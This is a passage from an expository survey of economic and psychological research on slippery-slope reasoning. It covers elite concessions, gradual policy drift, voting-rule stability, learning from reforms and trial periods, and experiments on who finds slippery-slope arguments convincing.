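Acemoglu regards the evidence for the theory as favourable but incomplete. The historical cases below include Britain's Reform Act of 1832. He also lists rival theories in which elites benefit from a wider franchise. In one, more voters make it harder for politicians to buy support with favours, which costs the elite money. In another, wider voting rights are part of a profitable investment in workers' skills. In either situation, the elite likes the final outcome and has no reason to refuse the first step.

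### Keeping control without formal power

The elite may also accept a reform because it expects to control the government anyway. Acemoglu presents a model in which a small group of landowners can spend money to gain actual power, for instance through lobbying. Democracy gives the citizens a fixed advantage in the struggle over policy. Each landowner spends until another dollar would bring exactly one dollar of benefit, which means spending more under democracy. In equilibrium the extra spending exactly cancels the citizens' advantage, so the landowners are as likely to get their way under democracy as without it.

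Losing formal power then costs the landowners only the extra money they spend. If that is less than they gain from the reform, they can accept it without any promise that further reforms won't follow. This result weakens if democracy also limits the landowners' actual power, because they then get their way less often. The formal power an elite gives up is therefore a poor measure of what it has to fear. An observer also needs to know how easily the elite could buy back its influence.

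### Concessions in small steps

Temporary transfers fail in the revolution model because the poor cannot count on them. *The Slippery Slope of Concession* (Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine, 2009) reaches a more optimistic result for a conflict between a likely winner and a likely loser, in which each concession may invite another demand. If both sides know the same facts and discount the future at the same rate, the likely loser can always avoid a wasteful fight through a series of small concessions. The series is time-consistent, meaning that continuing it remains worthwhile at every stage.

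In an invented example, an estate yields 10 a year and is worth 100 at a β of 0.9. A stronger neighbour could seize it, but the fighting would cost him 20, leaving him 80. If the owner pays him slightly more than 8 a year, peace is worth slightly more than 80 to him, so he never has a reason to attack. The owner keeps a little under 2 a year instead of losing everything. A single payment of 80 would not protect the owner, because the neighbour could take the money and seize the estate a year later.

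Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, likewise find that a continuous stream of payments keeps the peace better than a lump sum when neither side can commit. The peace can be self-enforcing even if the payments make the aggressor stronger. This result assumes that the parties are risk-neutral, and Schwarz and Sonin warn that it may fail if they are risk-averse.

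The owner expects further demands, but he pays because refusing would lead to a war he would lose. An actor who expects a slippery slope will therefore oppose the first step only if he also has a status quo worth defending and the means to defend it.

The two theories disagree about concessions mainly because they treat the threat differently. The neighbour can attack in any year, whereas the poor can revolt only occasionally. If the poor could revolt every year, the elite would have to keep paying them, and an income of 55 a year would be enough to prevent a revolution. The elite could credibly offer up to 60, which is what the poor would get under democracy. Transfers would then prevent a revolution whenever giving them the vote would, and the elite would never have to give up power. Small concessions can replace a transfer of power only if the threat is permanent.

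*The Slippery Slope of Concession* also examines what happens when its assumptions fail. The press summary *How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict* (2009) explains that conflict becomes harder to avoid if the likely winner is more impatient than the likely loser. The theorem also requires that the sides can divide what they are fighting over into small enough pieces, which is easy with an estate's income but not with a throne.

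### When power changes by chance

In the basic model, power changes hands only when somebody changes the regime. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) also lets payoffs and power change at random, as when an army deserts or a radical movement grows. To keep this manageable, it assumes that institutions and people both have a natural order, that preferences cross only once along it (as in the basic model), and that the distribution of power fits the same order.

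Their solution is a Markov voting equilibrium, in which decisions again depend only on present circumstances. In Acemoglu and colleagues' working-paper version, a change must take place if some group has the power to make it and expects a higher discounted payoff from it. The group takes into account every later change, including those that may occur by chance. The article proves that a Markov voting equilibrium in which nobody randomizes always exists, and gives conditions under which there is only one equilibrium. It also shows how the outcome changes when payoffs or power change (comparative statics).

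The calculation with *q* is a very small example of this kind of problem if *q* is the annual probability that the supporters of democracy become strong enough to get their way. Suppose that *q* is 0.2, so constitutional monarchy is worth 37.9 to the elite and it refuses. Then an unexpected event weakens the democrats, and *q* falls to 0.05. Constitutional monarchy is now worth 54.5, and the elite introduces it. The payoffs and the balance of power under absolute monarchy have not changed. A historian would not find the cause of this reform in the old regime, because the event changed only what would happen after the reform.

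The elite can postpone a reform it would accept today if it expects the reform to become safer. If *q* were to stay at 0.07, just under the limit of 0.074, the elite would accept the reform today. If it knows that *q* will fall to 0.01 next year, it prefers to wait, because reforming today is worth 63.4, while a year of absolute monarchy followed by reform is worth 64.3.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply their framework to political rights and repression in countries where extremist groups are a threat. Even if these groups never take power, their chance of doing so changes the value of a moderate reform.

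### Small steps and large ones

Result 5 of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's 2020 essay *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* is that institutions last longer if they rule out small changes. The basic model is consistent with this, even though the elite in it refuses a modest reform for fear of a larger one. That reform, constitutional monarchy, has only a modest effect on the elite's income, but it immediately gives the middle class full control over further changes. The model has no regime in which the elite gives up a small part of its power to people almost like itself, and this gap helps absolute monarchy survive.

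Gieczewski (2021), in *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations*, shows what happens when there is no such gap. He studies organizations that people can freely join and leave, such as cities. In his example, a city has a tax rate of 20 percent and its median voter prefers 18. A rate of 18 would attract different residents, whose median voter would want 16. A rate of 16 would lead to 15, and so on down to perhaps 10. The present median voter may like 18 best but prefer 20 to 10, so she has a reason to keep the rate at 20.

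If the city can change the tax by any amount, however, she cuts it. A tiny cut gives her an immediate gain roughly proportional to its size. It also passes control to a voter whose views are almost identical to hers, and who will therefore make almost the same choices she would have made. As the cut gets smaller, the harm to her from losing control shrinks faster than the gain, so some cut is always small enough to be worthwhile. The next median voter then faces the same choice.

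Gieczewski proves that such an organization can settle only on a myopically stable policy, one that its median member would keep even without looking ahead. Outside a certain neighbourhood of the resting point, the proof also assumes that the median member's choice prevails. Fear of a slippery slope can slow the slide but not stop it. A median voter who prefers the present tax to the final one will start the slide only if the final one is far enough off. The waiting time she needs grows roughly in proportion to β/(1 − β), from 9 units at a β of 0.9 to 99 at 0.99. The guaranteed delay that the elite needed grew similarly, from 8.7 years to 91.

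His formula for the speed of change shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose members vote often, their losses grow with the square of the distance from their ideal policy, and the median member always wants to go 30 percent of the remaining distance to the end point. Members who ignored the future would cover about half the distance in two votes. Members with foresight would take about 9 years to cover half the distance if their annual β were 0.9, and about 92 years if it were 0.99.

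Change is faster when the median member's ideal policy is further from the present one. It is slower when a small change hands control to someone with very different views, or when the next person in control would be less cautious about their own successors. The person who makes each small change gains very little from it. When members are very patient, starting the slide is worth barely more than keeping the present policy for ever. A reform that passes this way is therefore weak evidence that anyone in power wanted it much.

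Gieczewski extends the analysis to countries where those in power decide who else may vote. In his example, each voter would like to extend the vote to people about five percentiles below them on the income scale. If the law can draw the line at any income, the country reaches full democracy through many small extensions. If the law can only admit whole categories, such as landowners, taxpayers or men who can read, the process will probably stall permanently.

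This reconciles Result 5 with the basic model. The three regimes are like the broad legal categories, and absolute monarchy survives because the only available step is a large one. How small the steps must be for the slide to continue depends on how patient people are. For any given β below 1, the slide continues if the steps are small enough, but for any given set of steps, very patient people may stop it. If people become more patient while the steps become smaller, the outcome depends on which of the two reaches its limit first.

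Bai and Lagunoff found a related result earlier, in *On the Faustian Dynamics of Policy and Political Power* (2011). Policy in their model can also change by any amount, and it affects who will have power later, for example because wealth brings political influence. According to Gieczewski, they study equilibria in which choices respond smoothly to circumstances, and show that policy settles only at points where a decision-maker sure of keeping power forever would also leave it. Fear of losing power therefore doesn't make policy settle anywhere it otherwise wouldn't. Gieczewski objects that such smooth equilibria usually don't exist, and that the earlier analysis doesn't identify which of these points a society will reach or how fast. His own proof also covers equilibria in which policy moves in jumps.

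A slow slide can still end far from what most people want. In one of Gieczewski's examples, 60 percent of the population are moderates and 40 percent are more extreme, but extremists are more willing to join a moderate organization than moderates are to join an extreme one. The organization ends up with only extremists as members, and they make up just 28 percent of the population. People who dislike where a slope ends may therefore be right to worry even if every step is tiny.

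### More than one political dimension

All these models rely on some order among regimes or policies, such as from less to more democratic. In *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026) examine what happens without one. In their model, members of a group vote on who may belong to it, and care about membership only because it affects the group's decisions. If opinions lie on a single line and the group always chooses the median member's view, no majority wants to change the membership. Lageschulte and Nishimura prove that when opinions vary along two dimensions, for any reasonable way of reaching group decisions, there are populations in which a majority wants to change the membership. Membership can also cycle, and the cycles can be of any length.

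One of their examples concerns scientists who want action on an urgent issue about which nobody else has an opinion. The other members differ only along a line from left to right. If the scientists are in the political centre, they move the group's decision at a right angle to that line, and so away from every other member. All the others would then vote to exclude them. The scientists can remain only by moving far enough to the left or right to gain allies there.

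The basic model's procedure for identifying stable regimes works only when reforms cannot form a cycle. When they can, there is no final regime for an elite to fear, so it has to judge the whole cycle. As an invented example, suppose that a reform would make the country alternate forever between a year of constitutional monarchy and a year of democracy. At a β of 0.9, this cycle is worth 46.3 to the elite, so the elite refuses. If two years of constitutional monarchy came before each year of democracy, the cycle would be worth 55.1 and the elite would accept. A prediction then depends on how long each phase lasts, which is much harder to know than which regime a slippery slope ends in.

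Lageschulte and Nishimura assume that voters look only at the next change, so their cycles show what short-sighted groups may do. People who could see the cycle coming might refuse to enter it.

### Voters who do not look ahead

An elite that considers only the next year always prefers 7 to 5, so without foresight there is no slippery-slope opposition. The first reform then passes, but so do the later ones. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies a version of this problem in which voters use the current voting rule to decide whether to replace it. A rule is self-maintaining if no other rule can defeat it in such a vote. In the basic version, voters are short-sighted, and each prefers the rule under which they expect to be on the winning side more often.

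Gafni finds that dictatorship is the only self-maintaining rule among a broad class of rules if everyone is equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others, and indifferent voters may vote either way. Barberà and Jackson had earlier found that simple majority rule is the only stable rule when the same rule governs ordinary decisions and changes to itself. But they considered only rules that treat all voters alike, while Gafni also allows rules that favour particular people.

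In an invented example, a group of three can slide from majority rule to dictatorship in two steps. Under majority rule, Anna, Ben and Clara each get their way three times out of four. Someone proposes that a motion should pass whenever Anna or Ben supports it. Anna and Ben would still get their way three times out of four, so they are indifferent and may vote for the change. Clara would get her way only half the time, but the other two can outvote her. Under the new rule, Anna can pass any motion by herself, including one that makes her dictator. She passes that motion because she would then always get her way, and Ben now gets his way only half the time, like Clara.

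If Ben foresees this, he votes against the first change, which cannot pass without him. If he instead expected to seize power before Anna did, she would object. Unless their chances are exactly equal, one of them expects to lose and refuses, so majority rule survives. Slippery-slope opposition protects a fair arrangement here, as it protected the fourth member of the elite club.

Gafni considers this possibility in an extension with forward-looking voters, who may keep a rule because they fear what its replacement would lead to.

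## Models in which experience of a reform changes opinion

In the basic model, constitutional monarchy leads to democracy because it gives the decision to a middle class that already wanted democracy. A reform can also lead to further reform without giving anyone new formal power, if people who live under it come to like it and ask for more. An opponent who foresees this may refuse the first step.

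### Learning from public spending

In *The Politics of the Slippery Slope*, Parameswaran, Sekeres and Goldblatt (2025) model a country that votes on how much to spend on public goods. Poorer voters want more spending than richer voters do. Many voters are also misinformed and tend to underrate public programmes. After living under a programme, they revise their view of it, and support for a larger one grows. *The Slippery Slope*, Parameswaran and colleagues' summary of the article, illustrates this with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. People who get insurance under the law often change their minds about its value, and may then support more ambitious reforms.

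An invented example shows how this affects votes. A country of 100 voters has a small public health scheme and decides by majority each year whether to make it medium or large. The table gives what each group expects to receive per year.

| Group | Voters | Small scheme | Medium scheme | Large scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, informed | 30 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sceptics, before experience | 40 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
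| Sceptics, after a year of the medium scheme | 40 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Rich, informed | 30 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The sceptics wrongly think the scheme works badly. A year under the medium scheme would correct them, but the small one has too little effect to change their minds. If everyone votes on present preferences, the medium scheme beats the small one by 60 to 40 and the large one by 70 to 30. A year later the sceptics have changed their minds and join the poor in voting for the large scheme. The rich, who helped to bring in the medium scheme, drop from 5 to 1.

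If the rich look ahead, they vote differently. At a β of 0.9, they value a year of the medium scheme followed by the large one forever at 14, and keeping the small one at 40, so they side with the sceptics and the small scheme wins by 70 to 30. This is the first of the article's three strategic results, that informed wealthy voters may back a diluted reform because a moderate one would lead to a bolder one. The threshold formula from the basic model still applies. The rich gain 1 for one year and then fall by 4, so they refuse the medium scheme if their β is above 0.25.

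The rich like the medium scheme but fear that its success would win over the sceptics and lead to further reform. They would accept it if they expected it to disappoint the sceptics. In the basic model, the elite has no such reason to care how well a reform performs, because the middle class wants democracy in any case.

Misinformed voters can be strategic too. Suppose the sceptics expect a large scheme to fail so badly that the country returns to the small one after a year, but expect a medium scheme to perform poorly and last indefinitely. By their own estimates, the small scheme is worth 50, the large one 45 and the medium one 30. If they cannot keep the scheme small, they prefer the large one to the medium one. Parameswaran and colleagues' second result is that such voters push for an excessive reform in order to disappoint people, "teach a lesson" and bring about a rollback. This is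 a gamble because their beliefs may be false. In this example, the large scheme would work well, and the sceptics would have helped to establish it.

The third result is that the same tactic can leave the country without a stable majority. Suppose only the sceptics look ahead, so they rank the small scheme first, the large one second and the medium one last. The medium scheme still beats the small one by 60 to 40, but the large one now beats the medium one by 70 to 30, and the small one beats the large one by the same margin. Whichever scheme the country has, a majority wants another. Parameswaran and colleagues suggest that such cycles help to explain why some debates spiral or end in gridlock even when people's preferences seem clear. Foresight protected majority rule in the example of Anna, Ben and Clara, but here it removes the medium scheme's majority over the large one.

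These results depend on experience making people more supportive of a reform, and there is some evidence that it can. Metro Atlanta CEO's *Systematic Study of Policy Experiences Can Improve Policy Adoption* (2024) reports on research in the journal *Science* by the economist Stefano Carattini and his coauthors, who suggest that experience of a policy can change beliefs and raise public support. The article also notes that experience may increase opposition, and that researchers generally neglect how voters learn. Predicting a slide therefore requires evidence about the particular reform. Surveys and experiments could test whether people reason about slopes in this way at all.

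### Volokh's mechanisms

Volokh describes several other ways in which a first step can make a later one more likely, and applies them to the claim that gun registration would lead to confiscation. He considers six routes from registration to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier to carry out.

Without a registry, a government that wanted to confiscate guns would have to search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners will keep their guns. Searching every home would be expensive and would anger many people, including some who own no guns and might otherwise support a ban. With a registry, the police need to search only the homes of registered owners who fail to hand in their weapons. House-to-house searches would also violate the Fourth Amendment, the part of the American constitution that restricts searches, but an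 entry in the registry might give the police probable cause to search that owner's home. Voters who opposed confiscation only because of its cost may support it once a registry exists, without changing their view of guns.

The Volokh Conspiracy uses surveillance cameras to show how such a slide can happen through a series of votes. When there are no cameras, a proposal to install them for broader use fails because only 42 percent of voters support it. A proposal for limited use passes with 56 percent, because those voters are joined by another 14 percent who want limited use but consider broader use the worst option. Once the country has paid for the cameras, broader use passes with 60 percent. The original 42 percent still support it, and so do 18 percent who had objected to the expense but now want to use what they have bought. The 14 percent regret their first vote, since they could have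 prevented broader use by opposing limited use.

The 18 percent have what Volokh calls multi-peaked preferences, meaning that they prefer either extreme to the middle. They would rather have no cameras, or cameras in full use, than pay for cameras that do little. Such preferences make A unstable even though a majority chose it. A small group of swing voters can therefore cause a slide without most people changing sides.

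A first step can reduce more than the cost of equipment. The Volokh Conspiracy adds the effort of learning to run a new programme and the risk of running it badly. Some people may oppose statewide school choice only because they fear a botched launch. A limited programme could remove that fear by giving officials practice.

Volokh argues that slippery slopes are unlikely in an idealized world where everyone is fully rational, has unlimited time for politics and has single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it. In that world, if B is unpopular today, it will be unpopular tomorrow whether or not A passes. This holds only if the same people make both decisions, and in the basic model they do not.

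Registration might also change attitudes by making gun ownership look like a privilege that the government grants and can take back. This differs from learning in Parameswaran and colleagues' model, because people can draw this lesson from the law's existence without seeing its results. An ineffective registry could therefore change attitudes as much as an effective one.

Other steps succeed because they are too small to provoke resistance. A busy person may reasonably ignore a registration form, then the next small rule, and find after several that little of the original freedom is left. People who want to seem moderate also avoid resisting small steps, because it can hurt that reputation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* gives the example of someone who bases his vote on a ban on .50-caliber rifles. Neighbours who don't expect the ban to lead to broader laws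 may think him a bit extreme.

Inattention of this kind makes people less likely to oppose a first step for fear of later ones. Volokh thinks this is one reason advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association matter. They warn the public about later steps and encourage rules of thumb, such as opposing even minor proposals from groups known to want broader ones unless the benefits are clearly large. These rules save people the work of analyzing every bill, though a group that follows them risks looking extremist. Organizations may therefore strongly resist a small reform that most of the people they represent hardly notice.

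A reform can also shift political power. The simplest case, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, is a change in voting rules. If noncitizen immigrants tend to support broader immigration, giving them the vote may lead to more of it. Gun registration could shift power without changing the voting rules. If the paperwork discourages people from buying guns, there will be fewer owners to vote against confiscation. Winning registration might also give gun-control supporters political momentum, making it easier to persuade legislators to go further.

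### When voters don't know who will gain

Some reforms fail even though most people would welcome them afterwards and nobody fears a further step. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) attributes this to uncertainty about who will gain. In its example, which has the same proportions as the 100 mills, each person gains or loses 0.2. The country would gain an average of 0.04 per person, but the 60 percent who don't know whether they will gain each expect to lose 0.067, so the reform fails even though nobody is averse to risk or misjudges the total effect.

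Fernandez and Rodrik derive the same result from a model of trade. Workers in a protected industry can move to an export industry, but each must first pay for training and only then learns what the move itself will cost. Suppose a tariff cut is just large enough to make training worth its price on average. A worker who stays earns a wage that buys as much of his own industry's goods as before but fewer of the export industry's, so he is worse off. Training is expected to leave him no better off than staying, so he opposes the cut. If all the workers had known their moving costs in advance, those with low costs might have voted for it.

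Uncertainty can also help a bad reform to pass. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 90 percent of people don't know how they will fare. This group consists of 20 percent of the population who will gain 0.3 each and 70 percent who will lose 0.067 each, so each member expects to gain about 0.015 and votes yes. Once the reform passes, the 70 percent know they have lost and can repeal it, so mistaken reforms tend to be temporary. Voters who wrongly reject a good reform never learn how they would have fared, so they keep rejecting it.

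They find this pattern in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each country an authoritarian government opened trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the new policy's strongest defender. These cases fit the theory, but they also fit a model in which business had underrated free trade and changed its mind after experiencing it. In a comment on the article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), the economist Antonio Ciccone offers another explanation. A reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and they then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge beforehand. Support after a reform is therefore poor evidence of why people opposed it before.

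Uncertainty can block a reform even when nearly everyone expects to gain from it. *The Political Economy of Zero‐Sum Thinking* (2025) attributes this to how voters interpret other people's support. In an invented example, a reform gives one of three voters 4 and takes 1 from each of the other two, so a voter who knows nothing more expects to gain two thirds. Each voter has a small chance of privately learning how she will fare. Suppose that only a voter who knows she is the winner votes yes. An uninformed voter's choice then matters only if the other two split, in which case the one who votes yes must be the winner. The uninformed voter would therefore lose from the reform, so she votes no. The reform usually fails, even though all three voters probably expected to benefit.

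Status-quo bias is a simpler rival explanation. People often stick with what they have even when a change would make them better off. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) represents this bias as a cost of switching away from the existing option. In its example, the new option is worth 7 to each person if everyone adopts it and the old one is worth 6 if everyone keeps it, but a switching cost of 1.5 reduces the value of the new option to 5.5. People may therefore keep the old option without considering later reforms. A guarantee that no further reforms will follow would not change their decision, though it would satisfy the elite in the basic model.

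### What a trial period changes

Supporters of a contested reform often propose a trial, after which people can vote to keep or drop the reform. This works best if nobody knows whether the reform will succeed. Suppose that inspecting mills is equally likely to bring every owner 2 a year or to cost every owner 3 a year. A permanent scheme has an expected cost of half a unit a year, so the owners refuse it. A one-year trial has the same expected cost in its first year, but the owners can drop the scheme if it fails. With a β of 0.9, the trial is worth 8.5 to each owner, and they all accept.

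A trial is less helpful when owners know a scheme's total effect but not who will gain. In the example of the 100 mills, suppose 60 will gain one unit a year and 40 will lose one. The 60 owners who are unsure how they will fare can work out that the winners will form a majority after the trial and vote to keep the scheme. Each unsure owner expects to lose a third of a unit every year, starting with the trial, so he rejects the trial too. He would even oppose a free survey that told every owner how he would fare, because it would give the scheme a majority. If each mill could leave after the trial year, however, an unsure owner would expect to lose a third of a unit in that year and gain a third in every later year, and he would accept if his β were above one half.

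Fernandez and Rodrik identify another drawback of temporary reforms. People may need to invest before they benefit, and a temporary reform gives them less time to recover the money. If new machinery costs 3 and brings in 2 a year, a two-year reform leaves the owner 1 ahead, ignoring discounting, but a one-year trial leaves him 1 behind. Voters may therefore reject a trial of a reform they would have accepted if it were permanent.

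Opponents who expect a trial to win people over have the strongest reason to resist it. Return to the health scheme, and suppose that the country tries the medium version for a year. If the trial persuades the sceptics, the large scheme follows for ever, and otherwise the small one returns for good. Write *s* for the probability that it persuades them. At a β of 0.9, the trial is worth

5 + 0.9 × [40(1 − *s*) + 10*s*] = 41 − 27*s*

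to the rich, compared with 40 for keeping the small scheme. They accept the trial only if *s* is below 1/27, or about 4 percent. The better the evidence that the scheme works, the less willing they are to let the country try it. An opponent who is sure that it will fail has no such fear and may welcome a public test.

Volokh's mechanisms and status-quo bias have different implications, depending mostly on what remains when the trial ends.

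| Mechanism | Likely effect of a trial |
|---|---|
| The first step lowers the cost of the second | Cameras, registries and skills outlast the trial, so its expiry does not restore the old cost |
| A law's existence changes attitudes | People may infer less from a law that calls itself a test, until legislators renew it |
| Small changes escape notice | A trial looks smaller than a permanent law, so fewer people resist it |
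| The first step shifts political power | Anyone who gains a vote during the trial can help to decide whether it continues |
| People prefer the status quo | The trial is hard to start but also hard to end, because people get used to it |

Those who fear the outcome may also try to control what people learn from a trial. *Policy Experimentation, Political Competition, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* models a governing party and a rival that both care about voters' welfare but disagree about which policies work. If the governing party's choice affects whether people learn anything, the prospect of competing with the rival later gives it a further reason to distort policy. People may also learn more from a larger policy change. Callander (2008) cites the three years when the US Federal Reserve targeted growth in the money supply. The results were mixed and it abandoned the policy in October 1982,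 but the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that people learned so much from the experiment because it was so radical. Opponents who fear that a trial will succeed therefore have reason to ask for a more limited one.

A mill owner may refuse a trial on slippery-slope grounds, because he fears it will convert his neighbours. But he may also expect to end up among the losers, or not want to buy machinery for a single year. The town can help distinguish these motives by paying for the machinery and letting any mill leave after the trial. If he still refuses, fear of what his neighbours will learn becomes a more likely explanation, though he may just dislike change.

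## Experiments: do people reason this way?

The elite in the basic model must predict what the middle class will do with its new power, and the rich in the health example must predict how the sceptics will vote a year later. Psychologists have studied whether people find such predictions convincing when they hear them from others, and economists have studied whether people make them themselves when money is at stake. Some people accept quite weak slippery-slope arguments, but players in voting games often overlook a slippery slope that should change their vote.

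### Who finds the arguments convincing

*And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies of who accepts slippery-slope arguments and why. In a typical study, participants read six arguments about everyday matters and rated each on a nine-point scale from "completely illogical" to "completely logical". One argument was that a person who breaks a diet with one cookie tonight will want ten tomorrow and soon regain the 15 pounds they had lost. The instructions asked participants to judge whether the conclusion followed, not whether they agreed with it. The researchers avoided political topics such as abortion because people's existing opinions could have affected their ratings.

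Earlier research gave reasons to expect that conservatives, liberals or people at both extremes would be most receptive to slippery-slope arguments. Participants placed themselves on a political scale from left to right, and in all of the first seven samples, more conservative participants rated the arguments as more logical.

| Sample | Participants | Correlation between conservatism and ratings |
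|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 200 | 0.31 |
| United States, university | 276 | 0.16 |
| United States, online, new arguments | 251 | 0.30 |
| United States, online, rating likelihood instead of logic | 251 | 0.16 |
| Netherlands | 214 | 0.19 |
| Finland | 200 | 0.22 |
| Chile | 200 | 0.24 |

Across all 14 survey samples, the average correlation between ideology and ratings was 0.24, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.27. The relationship is consistent but modest, with ideology accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings. Political extremity made no reliable difference.

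To check whether conservatives simply rated everything higher, Anderson and colleagues gave some of 400 participants statements without a slope, such as that a person who breaks a diet with one cookie will have eaten extra calories. Conservatism was related to ratings of the slippery-slope arguments (0.20) but not of the plain statements (0.04), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The result was clearer in a further study of 500 people. Some read that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke, while others read only that if he spends the $5, he will soon be broke. Without the middle step, the relationship with ideology disappeared, and participants in general found the argument less logical.

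Adding a middle step to the argument shouldn't make the outcome seem more likely, because spending $20 tomorrow is only one of the ways Dan could go broke. The added step may draw attention to a route that people had missed, but it may also just make a better story. Asking for a mechanism, as Rizzo and Whitman do, is therefore only a partial protection against bad slippery-slope arguments, because someone still has to check whether each step is probable.

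Anderson and colleagues attribute the ideological difference partly to intuitive thinking. They gave 404 people two questionnaires about how they think, along with some trick questions. In one, participants had to name the third daughter of Emily's father, whose first two daughters are April and May. People who answer quickly tend to say June instead of Emily. More conservative participants relied more on intuition, which statistically accounted for 0.10 of the 0.36 relationship between conservatism and ratings in that study. These are correlations, so they don't prove that intuition causes the difference.

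An experiment with 501 people provides better evidence that intuition plays a role. Half were told to think carefully, ticked a box to confirm that they would, and had to wait ten seconds before rating each argument. Their average rating was 4.00, compared with 4.49 in the other half. Among conservatives, the average was almost a point lower with this treatment (4.00 compared with 4.97). Among liberals, it was about a fifth of a point lower, which was not significant. However, the difference between the effects on the two groups was not significant either, so it is uncertain whether careful thought matters more for conservatives.

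The same tendency appears in ordinary political talk, but only weakly. Researchers had ChatGPT rate about 57,000 comments from four political Reddit communities for slippery-slope thinking, from 0 for none to 2 for a lot. The conservative communities averaged 0.47 and the liberal ones 0.40. Two of the researchers also rated a sample and gave the same score as ChatGPT about two thirds of the time, so the measure is rough. Comments with more slippery-slope thinking also received more upvotes.

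Adelman, Verkuyten and colleagues (2021), in *On a slippery slope to intolerance*, had already developed a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person believes in slippery slopes in general. They tested it on six samples totaling 5,974 people. People with higher scores were more likely to agree with slippery-slope arguments from real debates. They were also less willing to tolerate the freedoms of groups other than their own, even after the analysis controlled for demographic and other psychological differences. They tended to have less trust in other people and a weaker sense of control. That fits the commitment problem, because a person who doubts other people's promises has more reason to fear what they will do with new power. But distrust may equally make people see slippery slopes that aren't there, and people with higher scores were also more inclined to believe in conspiracies.

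### What makes an argument convincing

*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three experiments on why people find some slippery-slope arguments stronger than others. In the first, people considered an argument stronger when the later step was more probable, as Volokh's inequality implies they should.

The next experiments examined the similarity between the first and last steps. The idea is that putting one thing in a category can shift the category's boundary, so that similar things also seem to belong. For example, if the town's inspectors may examine a mill's machines, examining its account books may come to seem like ordinary inspection too, but searching the owner's bedroom will not. Corner and colleagues found that people were more likely to put similar items in the same category, and that this made the slope argument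 stronger. In the last experiment, people who were more confident in their classifications also found the arguments more convincing, and the strength of this relationship depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were.

Similarity between regimes does not matter in the basic model, so people who judge a reform by how much it resembles something worse may worry about the wrong reforms. They may overlook a technical rule that gives someone else control over the next decision, and resist a rule that resembles a feared one but leaves everyone's power unchanged.

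The arguments in Anderson and colleagues' studies have a similar limitation, because the first step never gives someone else the right to make the next decision. Most of the arguments concern one person's habits, such as eating, spending or arriving late. A few involve others who ask for more, like students who redo one test and then want to redo every assignment. Careful thought may also have opposite effects in the two settings. It makes the cookie argument less convincing, but an elite in the three-regime game can discover the danger only by thinking ahead. These studies can show that people find a later step plausible, but not that it actually follows the first.

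### Stopping a project before others gain control

No published experiment seems to test the three-regime game directly. The closest voting game is in *Collective Experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2019), which simplifies a model from *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009). In that model, voters who can decide the outcome today resist trying a policy because they may lose that power as other voters learn how the policy affects them.

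In the experiment, three committee members vote on whether to start a risky project. Each is equally likely to be a winner, who would get 500 tokens from the project, or a loser, who would get 50. The safe alternative gives everyone 350. If the committee starts the project, each winner has an even chance of finding out that they are a winner, and everyone sees the news. Losers are never told that they are losers. The members then vote on whether to continue. If they do, winners who haven't found out get another chance to, and a last vote decides between the project and the safe alternative.

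Suppose one member has learned that she is a winner. Each of the other two now has a one in six chance of good news at the next stage. If one of them could make the last decision alone, he would want to continue, because he could return to the safe payoff if no good news came. Continuing would then be worth 375 tokens to him.

But the majority makes the last decision. If the third member gets good news and he does not, the two winners will outvote him, and the project will be worth only 140 tokens to him on average. This has a 5 in 36 chance of happening, so his expected loss is about 29 tokens. His expected gain is 25 tokens, because he has a 1 in 6 chance of getting 500 instead of 350. He should therefore vote to stop the project, though he would want to continue if nobody could outvote him later.

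Freer and colleagues ran the game with 96 undergraduates at George Mason University, who played 15 rounds in changing groups. Half of them voted at every stage. If they had looked ahead as the theory assumes, groups would have stopped the project whenever exactly one member had good news, and continued otherwise.

| Members with good news at the middle vote | Prediction | Share of groups that stopped |
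|---|---|---|
| None | Never stop | 41% |
| One | Always stop | 33% |
| Two or three | Never stop | 11% |

Groups stopped at least as often when nobody had good news, which slippery-slope opposition can't explain, so the 33 percent figure doesn't show that a third of the groups saw the danger. The groups seem to have judged the project by how promising it looked, not by who would control the last vote.

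Individual votes show how far ahead the players looked. At the last vote, where players only had to compare payoffs, their choices matched the theory's prediction 81.5 percent of the time. At the middle vote, where they also had to anticipate the last one, their choices matched 59.5 percent of the time. Among players who had received no good news, the figure for the middle vote was 49.9 percent, no better than chance. Over the 15 rounds, players improved at the last vote but not at the middle one.

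In theory, players had little incentive to get the middle vote right. If everyone voted correctly at the last vote, continuing would cost a player without good news only about 4 tokens on average. But players made mistakes at the last vote too. When only one member had good news, groups that had continued still adopted the project 37 percent of the time. Given how often groups adopted projects, continuing was worth only about 290 tokens to a player without good news, compared with 350 for stopping. The players therefore missed a slippery slope that was costing them about 60 tokens.

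Freer and colleagues attribute this to overoptimism. Players without good news overestimated their chances of being winners, so they voted for the project. Aversion to risk or to unequal payoffs can't explain their behaviour, because either would have made them stop more often.

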